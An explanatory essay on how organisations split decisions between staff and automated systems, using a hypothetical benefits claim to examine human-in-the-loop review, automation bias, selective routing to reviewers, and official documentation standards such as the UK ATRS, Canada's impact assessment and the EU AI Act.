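# Dividing work between people and automated systems, and when human review of AI outputs is meaningful

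## How people and software share a decision

Organisations that decide things about people, such as whether to grant a benefit, a loan or a job interview, now commonly split the work between staff and software. The software might gather records, calculate a score or draft a reply, and a member of staff might then correct or sign the result. *Automated processing* means the steps that software carries out on a case without a person acting on it. A *reviewer* is a person who checks an automated output and can accept, change or reject it. Whether the software applies fixed rules that a programmer wrote or uses artificial intelligence (AI) that learns patterns from past cases, someone has to work out what the person adds.

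Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an overseer's presence does not make oversight reliable, though people often propose a "human in the loop" as the remedy for risky automation. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises the EU institutions' own use of personal data, similarly warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes, and that organisations should not use that person to deflect blame from the system.

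Anyone who runs, buys or regulates such a system faces two questions. How should an organisation divide the steps between people and software, and record that choice? And when do the steps given to people change the outcome?

### One claim, from form to appeal

A hypothetical benefits agency handles 10,000 claims a month with the help of a scoring system. The software company that built the system is the *provider*, the organisation that develops an AI system or markets it under its own name. The agency is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its work. This set-up is fairly ordinary. Spain's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), describes much the same process for social benefits, in which AI extracts data from the applicant's documents, checks them against other records and drafts a resolution for an employee to validate and sign.

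A cleaner applies for a housing benefit open to people who earn less than €1,200 a month. Her claim goes through seven stages.

1. Data entry. A clerk copies her form into the system, including the €1,000 a month she earns. The software fetches her tax record, which shows €2,000 for March, because her employer paid February's wages late.
2. Score. The software compares the claim with thousands of old ones and produces a number from 0 to 100. The higher the number, the more the claim resembles those that staff once marked as ineligible. Hers comes out at 78.
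3. Threshold. The agency's managers have drawn a line at 70, and the software checks on which side of it the claim falls.
4. Recommendation. The officer's screen shows "Refuse", with the reason "income above limit".
5. Decision. An officer opens the claim and can refuse it, approve it or ask for payslips. This officer has a long queue, and refuses.
6. Letter. The software prints and posts the refusal and closes the payment file.
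7. Appeal. The cleaner sends in her payslips. An appeals officer spots the late wages and grants the benefit, eleven weeks after she first applied.

A person could have changed the result at any of these points. The clerk could have noted the late wages, the score's designer could have used a three-month average instead of a single month, and someone could have read the letter before it went out. The threshold is the least visible of these points and probably the most powerful. Suppose that 1,500 of the month's claims score 70 or more, and 900 score 80 or more. Without opening any files, a manager who raises the threshold from 70 to 80 turns 600 refusal recommendations into approvals, including the cleaner's.

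When the agency promises human review, it means review by the officer at stage 5. By then, the software and the people who configured it have already picked the records that count, weighed them and put a one-word answer on the screen. The EDPS says more generally that what users of decision-support systems see often reflects a series of intermediate steps the system has already completed. An officer who sees "income above limit" and no monthly breakdown has little reason to suspect late wages.

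Australia's Robodebt scheme was a real and much larger case of the cleaner's problem. Between 2016 and 2019, it matched tax office data against the income that welfare recipients had reported, and mismatches often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

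### Output, recommendation, decision, action

People often use these four words as if they meant the same thing. In the cleaner's case the *output* is the 78, an estimate about her claim with no instruction attached. The *recommendation* is "Refuse", which combines the estimate with the agency's threshold to propose a course. The *decision* comes when someone adopts that course. The *action* is whatever then changes in the world, here a letter in the post and a closed payment file. (In a looser sense "output" covers anything the software produces, the recommendation included, and that is the sense in which a reviewer checks outputs.)

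In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution in almost the same way, and apply a different test to each. A prediction must be accurate and fair, and a recommendation must have proper grounds. For a decision, they ask whether the person who adopted the recommendation exercised "a judgement or a reflex" and could in fact have overridden it. For an execution, they ask whether it was authorised and whether anyone can undo it.

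Applying those tests to the cleaner's claim reveals more than one fault. The 78 may be a sound statistical estimate, since most people whose tax record shows €2,000 probably do earn too much. But the recommendation rests on one unusual month, which is weak evidence, and the officer could have asked for payslips but didn't. The action is also only partly reversible, because the agency can pay the arrears later but cannot undo an eviction.

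The agency could also merge the stages. If it connected the threshold straight to the printer, any score of 70 or more would send a letter, and there would be no moment between recommendation and action at which anyone could step in. A less obvious merger happens when the officer stays in place and clicks "confirm" because the screen shows "Refuse". The EDPS argues that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process becomes in effect an automated one, and it borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. (Whether the law also treats such a decision as automated depends on separate legal tests.)

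*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output despite available evidence against it, or to miss what the system did not flag. *Rubber-stamping* is routinely approving automated outputs without assessing them. They can occur separately. An officer with automation bias may read the cleaner's payslips and still trust the system's output of 78, while one who rubber-stamps never looks at them.

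Understaffing can make rubber-stamping almost inevitable. Reviewing 10,000 claims a month at ten minutes each takes about 1,670 hours, which is full-time work for roughly twelve officers at 140 hours each. If the agency has only four, they can give each claim a little over three minutes, even if the procedure manual requires more.

### In, on and over the loop

The "loop" comes from control engineering. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces the image to a diagram by Sheridan and colleagues, who added a person to a machine's cycle of sensing, responding and sensing again. Because this loop returns to its starting point, a person inside it affects what happens next. In the weaker sense used in offices, a colleague who is copied on emails is "in the loop". A manager who gets a copy of every refusal letter is in the loop in this weaker sense, but cannot stop any of the letters.

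Three terms describe how people and software share a decision. With a *human in the loop*, a person must act on each case before the output takes effect. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. With a *human over the loop*, a person sets the system's goals and limits and reviews its overall results, without following individual cases.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person in the loop, who must approve a decision before it takes effect, from a person on the loop, who can stop a decision that would otherwise take effect. Two versions of the agency could have the same screen, score and staff, but one posts a refusal only after an officer approves it, while the other posts it unless an officer objects within 48 hours. The difference shows when the officer is absent, because claims pile up in the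 first version while letters still go out in the second. Baum and Laux point out that a well-known scale of automation levels puts these two designs on neighbouring rungs, as if the second were just slightly more automated, even though the person's role has changed in kind.

An officer in the loop can stop the cleaner's letter before it does any harm, and can do the same for each of the other 9,999 claims, which is the main attraction of the arrangement. It is also slow and expensive, and Darapaneni and colleagues describe how it degrades into rubber-stamping when volume rises. Even a careful officer can miss an error that affects many claims, because claims arrive one at a time. If the tax check goes wrong for everyone with late wages, and their claims are spread across twelve desks, each officer sees only a few odd files, so nobody notices the pattern.

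Suppose the software sends the letters itself while a supervisor on the loop watches a dashboard. The supervisor can halt the run when refusals triple overnight, but one wrong letter among 1,500, such as the cleaner's refusal, doesn't move the chart. The supervisor must also keep watching a screen on which usually nothing happens, and Darapaneni and colleagues list fading vigilance and alert fatigue as typical failures of this arrangement.

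Baum and Laux judge timing by whether the person can intervene before the output takes effect, however long that takes. If the agency holds its letters until Friday and the supervisor checks the batch on Thursday, the check can still help the cleaner, whereas a check the following Monday can help only later claimants.

The agency's director, who is over the loop, reads quarterly totals. These might show that appeals officers overturn 40% of refusals based on a single month's income. The director can then order a three-month average or suspend the system, which removes the cause of the error instead of correcting wrong refusals one by one. These changes come too late to help the cleaner. The director also learns little from the totals if the agency doesn't count the right thing or if few people appeal.

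Darapaneni and colleagues suggest that organisations combine the three kinds of oversight according to what is at stake. In their scheme, someone over the loop approves the system for use, someone on the loop monitors it, and someone in the loop decides cases that exceed a certain value or involve vulnerable people.

Official documents use the "loop" terms differently. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, which Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission issued in 2020, treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as synonyms, and gives the example of a driver who changes the settings of a GPS route during the trip. The European Commission's expert group on AI, whose 2019 definitions appear in *Human Agency and Oversight*, used "on the loop" for human involvement in both designing the system and monitoring it. For overall control, including the choice of when to use the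 system, the group preferred "human in command". Baum and Laux have no separate "over" category, and count both setting limits in advance and reviewing logs afterwards as ways of being on the loop. A policy that promises a "human on the loop" could therefore mean a supervisor who can stop the system while it runs or a committee that reviews its logs later.

### Four people and one phrase

"Human in the loop" is an even looser term. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to three traditions: aviation, where the person prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential acts; and machine learning, where people's responses help to train the model. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends "in/on the loop" to nearly everyone involved with a system, from those who define its requirements to those with the final power to override it. *What does "human in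 the loop" actually mean?* (Saxton, 2026) is mainly about weapons. Saxton accepts that the phrase has a concrete meaning in machine learning, but complains that it still sounded reassuring when people began using it in other fields.

At the benefits agency, the phrase could refer to any of four people.

Two years ago, the labeller marked old claims as eligible or ineligible to train the software. She has never seen the cleaner's claim, but if she saved time by marking every mismatch with the tax record as ineligible, the software learned to do the same.

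The rule designer chose the single month of income and the threshold of 70, and so affects every claim at once without looking at any of them. In Baum and Laux's terms, the designer is usually a switch rather than a gate, but only as long as they can still revise the rules once the system is running.

The case reviewer, the officer at stage 5, is the only one of the four who deals with the cleaner's own claim before the refusal takes effect.

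The appeals officer reviews the case afterwards, with better evidence and probably more time, but only if the claimant appeals. Some claimants don't, because they don't understand the letter or they give up. Mistakes in a claimant's favour rarely reach the officer either, since hardly anyone appeals against a payment. An agency that judged its system by appeals alone would therefore miss most mistakes of that kind.

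The agency needs all four roles, but it could dismiss every case reviewer, keep the other three roles and still truthfully advertise a human in the loop under some definitions. In *Humans in the Loop*, Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025) suggest more useful questions about any such person: which options they have, what data they see, whether they have enough time, and what responsibility they carry for the result. For the cleaner, the most important answers concern the officer at stage 5, who had a one-word recommendation, no monthly breakdown and perhaps three minutes.

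## Deciding which tasks to automate

*Function allocation* is the choice of which tasks go to people and which to machines. Research on it began in air traffic control. *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system* (Fitts, 1951) listed eleven things that either people or the machines of the day did better. People were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts learned long ago, reasoning from examples and exercising judgement. Machines were better at fast or forceful movement, routine repetition, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculation and other deduction, and doing many things at once.

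A designer following the list literally would automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. The benefits agency has roughly done that, since software matches the records and officers judge the result. But the software that gave the cleaner a score of 78 generalised from thousands of old claims, and Fitts listed reasoning from examples as something people do better. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list as a description of how engineers usually divide work, but accept that advances in machines have made some of its statements outdated. Fitts's own group had warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later do, and by 1962 Fitts was calling the list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

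### Levels and stages

The list also assigns each task entirely to one side, whereas an officer and a scoring system usually share it. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied people who steer underwater vehicles and mechanical arms remotely, and proposed a scale of ten levels of automation. In its usual wording, the person does everything at level 1. At levels 2 to 4, the computer offers options, narrows them down or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes in time. From level 7 to level 9 it acts first and tells the person less and less about it, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person. Baum and Laux's complaint about neighbouring levels applies to levels 5 and 6, where a human in the loop becomes a human on the loop.

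A single number such as "Level 5" describes who approves the refusal, but not who picked the tax record behind it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore proposed in 2000 that designers set a level separately for each of four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. In the cleaner's claim, the level is different at each stage.

| Stage | What happens now | Degree of automation | A possible alternative |
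|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | A clerk types in the form; software fetches the tax record | High | Software also asks for payslips when the form and the tax record disagree |
| Analysing | Software turns the records into a score | Complete | Software shows the income month by month beside the score |
| Choosing | The screen shows "Refuse"; an officer accepts or changes it | Middling | The screen shows the evidence and no recommendation |
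| Acting | Software posts the letter and closes the payment file | High, once the officer clicks | Software pays approved claims at once but holds refusals for two days |

The officer has a say only at the choosing stage, but the mistake occurred at the gathering stage, when the software fetched a single month's income. The agency could automate more of the gathering and less of the choosing, and both changes would probably help the cleaner.

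The model doesn't specify which levels the agency should pick. Researchers who use it generally expect more automation to improve routine work but leave people less ready to cope when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, doubt that such predictions carry over to complex workplaces. In a reply to a paper by their colleague Kaber, they agree that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators in such workplaces do, and that researchers should spend less time on artificial tasks. The four stages therefore describe a design well but are less reliable for predicting how it will perform.

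### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known argument about what automation leaves to people comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper is mainly about process plants, where operators monitor automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong. Its core argument has four premises.

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify, and leave people with those they "cannot think how to automate".
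2. The leftover tasks are harder than average. An operator takes over when the process is already misbehaving, and so needs more skill than usual and less to do.
3. Skill depends on practice. Manual control deteriorates without use, people recall best what they use often, and they build up working knowledge only by acting and seeing the result.
4. The tasks that the designer automated used to supply much of that practice.

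Automation therefore makes the person's remaining job harder and leaves them worse at doing it. The better the automation works, the less often anyone has to step in, so Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. The loss of skill is delayed because the first people to supervise an automated plant are former manual operators who still have the old skills, which their successors won't have.

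Something similar could happen at the agency. An officer who has handled ordinary claims for ten years has seen plenty of wage records in which an empty month comes before a double one, and would recognise late wages in the cleaner's file. A recruit who sees only the claims that the software flags may never learn what an ordinary record looks like. (Bainbridge inferred the loss of skill from comparisons of experienced and inexperienced operators; researchers have since measured it directly.)

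Bainbridge also argues that people monitoring a system cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Forcing them to keep a log doesn't help much, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If managers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, Bainbridge calls checking those decisions "an impossible task", because it is unclear what standard the operator should use.

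The last step of that argument seems too strong for office work. A person monitoring a control room sees much the same readings as the computer and has little time. But a benefits officer can ask for payslips the software never had and leave the claim open until they arrive. With better evidence, the officer can correct a system that is more accurate on average. The premises about practice still apply to office work, since they don't depend on speed.

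One reply to the main argument is that its first premise describes a habit designers can change. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. Where people must check the details of a computer's decisions, Bainbridge would have the computer use methods and a pace they can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. The agency could have its officers decide some ordinary claims from scratch every week, though this would use up part of the time that automation saved.

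De Winter and Dodou defend Fitts by pointing out that the 1951 report had already urged "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor complex machines and take over when they break down. The report even gave the example of pilots who lose their skill by relying on the autopilot. This is fair as history, but it hardly weakens Bainbridge's argument. It shows that the warnings were there from the start and that later readers mostly remembered the list.

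### The objection that machines change the task

A more radical criticism is that designers should stop asking who does what. Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" rest on substitution, the idea that a machine can take over a person's task while everything else stays the same. In their view, automation transforms the work, so people have to adapt their skills and routines, and no division of tasks made beforehand can capture this. They would rather ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

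*The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) takes an example from an older study of anaesthetic teams. A hospital introduced new computer equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery, which created a job that no one had been allocated. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the teams had to plug in the cables, label and zero each channel, assign the channels to a particular window and call that window up before every operation. They came to call the result the "normal" screen, although someone had to rebuild it each time.

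Reviewing an AI system's work is also a different job from doing the work oneself. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many went through the tests one by one, as they would when grading, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches suited to reviewing, such as working out where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops recorded how people felt about the work and did not establish which approach catches the most errors, but the results are consistent with the idea that people who know how to do a task may not know how to oversee it.

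Defenders of function allocation answer that somebody has to decide who does each task. Either a clerk or a program will fetch the cleaner's tax record, and advice to make them good team players doesn't settle which. De Winter and Dodou complain that theories of human–machine partnership give no explicit answers and are hard to test. They also cite Lintern, who thinks that people who give up on deciding this can't expect engineers to take them seriously.

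Dekker and Woods identify a real mistake, so I think it would be wrong to describe the two camps as answering different needs.

An agency that only fills in the four stages has planned the software's work but not the officers' new job. It can allocate tasks without making this mistake if it treats the first division as a draft and watches what the officers end up doing.

### Sending only some claims to a person

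The agency can also automate a task for only some claims. In *selective routing*, the system finishes some cases and sends the rest, usually the uncertain ones, to a person. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) traces the idea to a rule by Chow for when a classifier should decline to answer. A later approach, "learning to defer", also takes account of how well a human expert is likely to do on the case. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) credits it to Madras and colleagues in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020.

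A simple version of the rule needs four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the system is wrong about a claim, *q* the chance that the result is still wrong after review, *L* the loss from an error and *c* the cost of the review. Without review the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With review it is *q* × *L*, plus *c*. Review is worth its cost when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose that 8,000 of the agency's 10,000 monthly claims are easy and 2,000 are hard. The system errs on 1% of the easy claims (80) and 16% of the hard ones (320), for a total of 400 errors. The agency now sends only the hard claims to officers, who spend four minutes on each and get 6% wrong. Errors on the hard claims fall to 120, and total errors fall by half, to 200. The reviews take about 133 hours, roughly a month's work for one officer.

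If an officer's time costs €30 an hour, each review costs €2. Review lowers the chance of error on a hard claim by ten percentage points, so it is worth the money whenever an error costs more than €20. Wrongly refusing someone housing benefit surely costs more than that. On an easy claim, even a flawless officer could lower the chance of error by only one percentage point, and review would add mistakes if the officer erred more often than the system.

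Whether a claim is worth reviewing depends on the cost of a mistake as well as the uncertainty. If review cuts the chance of error by one percentage point on a claim where a mistake would cost €5,000, it saves €50 on average. A ten-point cut on a claim where a mistake would cost €15 saves €1.50, which is less than the review costs. An agency that routes claims by uncertainty alone would send the second claim to an officer instead of the first.

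### What the rule takes for granted

The agency never observes *p* for an individual claim. It has only the system's stated confidence, so the rule works only if that confidence is well calibrated. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) defines calibration as a match between confidence and accuracy, so 84% of the predictions to which a system assigns 84% confidence should be correct.

The cleaner's claim shows how this can go wrong. Based on that one month's income, it looks like a clear refusal, so the system may well be confident, class it as easy and post the letter with no officer involved. Whether the law then treats the refusal as solely automated is a separate question. Calibration on average wouldn't protect her. If 400 of the 8,000 easy claims involve late wages, and 60 of the 80 errors are in that group, the system is wrong on 15% of those claims even though its error rate across all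 easy claims is 1%.

Developers can improve a model's calibration without changing its predictions. In *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction* (2026), rescaling a model's confidence cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 8.9 to 3.3 percentage points, while its ratings of crash severity stayed the same. Withholding the 144 least certain of 718 test records then modestly raised the model's score on the rest, from 0.522 to 0.560, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model had underrated 62% of the most severe crashes, and rescaling confidence can't correct such errors.

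People can sometimes compensate for poor calibration. In the experiments in *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants who used an AI system repeatedly learned to adjust for confidence that was too high or too low, and even for confidence that rose as accuracy fell. But they saw the AI's confidence on each case. Under selective routing, the software uses the confidence score to route claims before any officer sees them, so an officer who comes to suspect that the system is overconfident can't adjust for it on the claims the system keeps.

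Reviewer accuracy matters just as much. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) tested routing with simulated reviewers in an environmental case study. Without review, the system was right 92.7% of the time. Routing that ignored the reviewers' error rate raised this to 93.6% when reviewers were 95% accurate, but lowered it to 91.3% when they were 90% accurate. Accounting for the error rate reduced the harm from poor reviewers but did not eliminate it. With reviewers who were 70% accurate, overall accuracy was still only 84.2%. The cost of a missed case also mattered. When that cost was low, review slightly increased total costs, but when it was twenty times higher, review cut them by 78%.

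Software can also be right about cases it is uncertain about. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) examined software that labels every pixel of an image, and found that a single uncertainty threshold wasted review on pixels that were already labelled correctly. With one way of measuring uncertainty, a routing rule that also used confidence removed 48.8% of the errors by deferring 10.9% of the pixels, while another rule deferred 25% and removed fewer errors. At the agency, a claim right on the income limit may be as hard to judge for an officer with the same file as it is for the software. In that case, *p* − *q* is close to zero and the four minutes achieve almost nothing.

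For this reason, the share of claims sent to officers is a poor measure of quality. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on AI agents in companies, argues that a deferral rate doesn't show what happens to the deferred cases, and it evaluates human review as part of the system. It looks for the cheapest arrangement that meets a set reliability standard. A public agency might prefer this approach to the bare rule, which would allow any number of wrong refusals as long as preventing them cost more than *L*.

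Both error rates can change after the agency has measured them. Officers who need four minutes for a hard claim will do worse if a surge in applications leaves them two. Selective routing also closely resembles the arrangement Bainbridge warned about, since the software handles the easy claims and leaves the hard ones to the officers. The officers in the example, who err on 6% of hard claims, may have learned the job on ordinary claims. If successors without that practice err on 16%, review prevents no errors and still takes 133 hours a month.

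The agency could also send a random 5% of the easy claims to officers without showing them the system's answer. That would take about 27 hours a month, give the officers some of the practice Bainbridge had in mind, and show whether the system's error rate on those claims is really 1%. At that rate, a month's sample of 400 claims would contain only about four errors, so the agency would need several months of results before it could trust the figure.

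## Documenting the split between automated and human work

An agency that divides work between its officers and its software has to document the division so that people outside the team can check it. How much they can check depends on how specific the record is. "Our staff review claims" is true even if one officer opens only one file, but an auditor could disprove "Four officers review 10,000 claims a month" by comparing it with the staff rota.

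### Six questions about each stage

A checkable record answers the same six questions for every stage of a case:

1. Who or what acts?
2. What does the person see?
3. What may the person change?
4. How many cases does each person handle, and how long do they have for each?
5. What happens if nobody acts?
6. What has the organisation measured about the results?

What happens if the person does nothing shows whether they are in the loop or on it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), supports asking what the person sees. Its *Documentation* advises organisations to record how staff receive a model's result, how error rates and uncertainty appear on the screen, and what training the staff have had.

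Measuring the officers' work requires three figures. The *override rate* is the share of all automated outputs that the officers change. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that they fix. The *wrongful override rate* is the share of correct outputs that they change to wrong ones.

For the benefits agency as it works now, with invented measurements, the record might look like this.

| Stage | Who or what acts | What they see | What they may change | Monthly volume and time | If nobody acts | Measured result |
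|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry | Six clerks; software fetches the tax record | The claimant's form | Any entry; they may add a note | 10,000 claims; 5 minutes each | The claim waits | Typing errors on 1% of forms |
| Score | Software | Nobody watches | Only the provider can alter the formula | 10,000 claims; seconds each | It runs automatically | Not measured separately |
| Threshold and recommendation | Software applies the managers' line at 70 | Managers see monthly totals | Managers may move the line | 1,500 "Refuse", 8,500 "Approve" | The line stays at 70 | 400 wrong recommendations (4%) |
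| Decision | Four officers | The recommendation and a one-line reason; no monthly income | They may approve, refuse or ask for payslips, but not alter the score | 2,500 claims per officer; about 3 minutes each | The claim waits, unpaid | Override rate 2%; catch rate 25%; wrongful override rate 1% |
| Letter | Software | Nobody reads it | Nothing | 10,000 letters | It goes out the same day | Not measured |
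| Appeal | Two appeals officers | The whole file and any new evidence | The whole decision | 120 appeals; 2 hours each | The refusal stands | 45 appeals succeed |

The row for the officers deserves a second look. They correct 100 of the 400 wrong recommendations, and they change 96 of the 9,600 correct ones to wrong ones. That makes 196 changes, an override rate of about 2%, which looks like evidence of people thinking for themselves. But the number of errors falls only from 400 to 396, at a cost of 560 working hours. An agency that published the override rate alone would hide this, probably from itself as well. (To find the other two rates, it needs someone to establish the right answer independently for a sample of claims.)

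Suppose the agency replaced the table with the line "A human makes the final decision." The line would be accurate, but it would leave out that the officer never sees the monthly income, can't change the score and has about three minutes per claim. Readers also couldn't tell whether an unopened claim waits or goes ahead, or how many errors the review removes. The line would still be true if the agency cut its officers from four to one, which would leave 50 seconds per claim.

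Real entries can be as short as one sentence. *'There will always be a human intervention'*, a thread on the British welfare advisers' forum rightsnet, discusses data protection assessments that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) released under freedom of information law. The assessments cover DWP's targeted case reviews, in which staff check benefit claims that an algorithm has selected. In one assessment, DWP had redacted all of part 22. In another, the only words an adviser could find in that part were those in the thread's title.

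### What the official forms ask for

Governments and standards bodies have produced several templates for such records, and none of them covers all six questions.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a form that public bodies complete for publication on a government website. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) announced the current version, version 4, which came out in May 2025. An early specification, the *Algorithmic transparency data standard*, had a field called "Human decisions" for "the decisions that people take in the overall process, including human review options". Another field, "Provided information", was for "how much and what information the algorithmic tool provides to the decision maker". A record that the Department for Work and Pensions published in December 2025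 instead has the headings "Integration into broader operational process", "Human review", "Frequency and scale of usage", "Required training" and "Appeals and review". It has no separate field for what the decision maker sees, so a department can now omit this information without leaving a field blank.

The official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), recommends around 150 words for the part on decision-making. Its model answer, for a fictional council that allocates school places, covers some points quite well. Officers see a map of the applicants' homes and how each factor contributed to a child's allocation, and they can override the tool. The council counts the overrides and successful appeals. But the example doesn't include the number of officers or the time they have. It also describes the tool's output as a recommendation in one field and as "approx. 3000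 decisions" in another, although the form should help people distinguish between the two.

Canada uses a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Federal departments must complete it even for systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The version described in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Departments complete it once when design begins and again before launch, then publish the second version. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires them to update it whenever the system's functions or scope change.

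The form's questions about human involvement are mostly yes/no, such as whether a person can override the system and whether the department logs overrides. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticises this style after examining a completed assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. Officials had to answer questions like "Are the stakes of the decision very high?" with no room to elaborate.

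The score from these answers places a system in one of four impact levels. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the directive requires specific points of human involvement in the process at the two highest levels, where a human must also make the final decision.

The benefits agency could score 90 of the 169 possible risk points, or 53%, which puts its system at Level III, where a human must decide. If the agency also earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, it passes the 80% mark, and the form deducts 15% from its risk score. The score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II. Good answers about consultation, data quality and privacy can therefore remove the requirement that a human decide. The instructions also tell departments to pick the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is prudent for mitigation questions, but for risk questions it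 means that not knowing the answer lowers the measured risk.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides the paperwork between provider and deployer. Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market. Under Annex IV, this documentation must include an "assessment of the human oversight measures needed in accordance with Article 14" and cover the technical measures that help deployers interpret the outputs. Article 13 requires instructions for use that describe the same measures to the deployer, along with the system's accuracy and, where relevant, how to collect and read its logs.

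A provider could use these documents to warn the agency that officers need to see income month by month. The provider can't fill in the rest of the row, because it doesn't know that the agency has only four officers. Article 27 partly addresses this by requiring public bodies and some other deployers to describe how they carry out human oversight, but it doesn't require them to state the minutes available per case or a catch rate.

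In version 1.0 of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to define "roles and responsibilities for human-AI configurations" and to document how people may use and oversee a system's output. Another item reads "Processes for human oversight are defined, assessed, and documented". This goes further than the UK form, since "assessed" implies that someone checks whether the process works. But NIST prescribes no form, so one organisation could satisfy the item with the agency's full table and another with a paragraph of policy.

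System cards are reports that AI developers publish when they release a model. They mainly present tests of the model's abilities and safety. If the product is an agent that acts on a user's behalf, the card may also describe when the agent stops to ask for approval. OpenAI's 2025 card for Operator, a web-browsing agent, reported how often it asked users to confirm risky steps in test tasks. This measures whether the software gives people a chance to object, but not whether they notice that something is wrong, which a developer couldn't determine in the agency's case. *Dynamic Documentation* finds a similar split between impact assessments, which describe a system's effects with little technical detail, and the older, shorter model cards, which give technical detail but little description of effects.

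### Two records from the Department for Work and Pensions

Two of DWP's published UK records concern benefits, and so are easy to compare with the agency's.

DWP's *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching* describes a tool for a benefit paid to people whose illness or disability limits their work. Claimants describe their condition in their own words, and the software matches the description to a code on DWP's list. An earlier version compared spellings and matched "Chronic Fatigue" to "Chronic Renal Failure". It matched 35% of conditions correctly, compared with 87% for the language model that replaced it.

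DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes software that looks for likely fraud in requests for an advance on a first benefit payment. The software refers high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or declines them.

| Question | Medical matching (February 2025) | Advances model (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what acts? | Software matches the condition and registers the claim; an agent then reviews the case and decides | The model refers high-risk requests; an employee decides those |
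| What does the person see? | The match, the claimant's form and an on-screen task to check the code | "All available and relevant information", but no risk rating |
| What may they change? | The code and the award | The outcome of the request |
| Volume and time? | 780,000 cases since July 2020; no time per case | Volume withheld; no time per case |
| What if nobody acts? | Not stated | Not stated |
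| Measured results of review? | None; only the software's accuracy | None; only the model's success against a control group |

The medical record is fairly candid. DWP lists the possibility that human review is "not meaningful" as a risk, and responds with staff training and the on-screen task. But DWP gives no override rate to show whether these work. On its figure of 91.4% average accuracy, 86 of every 1,000 matches are wrong until an agent corrects them, and readers can't tell how many are corrected. They can work out that the tool has saved 42,500 hours over 780,000 cases, or a little over three minutes a case. If agents used to spend some of that time reading what claimants wrote, the saving might come partly from less careful reading.

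The record also contradicts itself about who decides. DWP writes that the tool "does not make a decision", but in the next sentence describes "the decision being made at the point by the system", namely whether the claimant is eligible. The other fields make it fairly clear that an agent decides, but this confusion appears in a document whose main purpose is to explain the tool's role to the public.

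The Advances record describes a better design. DWP mixes the high-risk referrals with requests from a control group and doesn't tell the employee that the model made the referral, so the employee can't simply follow the model's rating. The employee might still assume that any referred request is suspicious. How far the mixing prevents this depends on the size of the control group, which the record doesn't give. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* describes a similar mix of high and low scores. The campaign group concluded that the algorithm did not influence the outcome of a caseworker's review, but complained that DWP should have published the details before introducing the algorithm.

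DWP says the model is about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud risk. That figure compares employees' decisions on requests the model selected with their decisions on randomly selected ones, so it measures how well the model chooses requests for review. If employees wrongly decline some requests, those mistakes may count as successes for the model.

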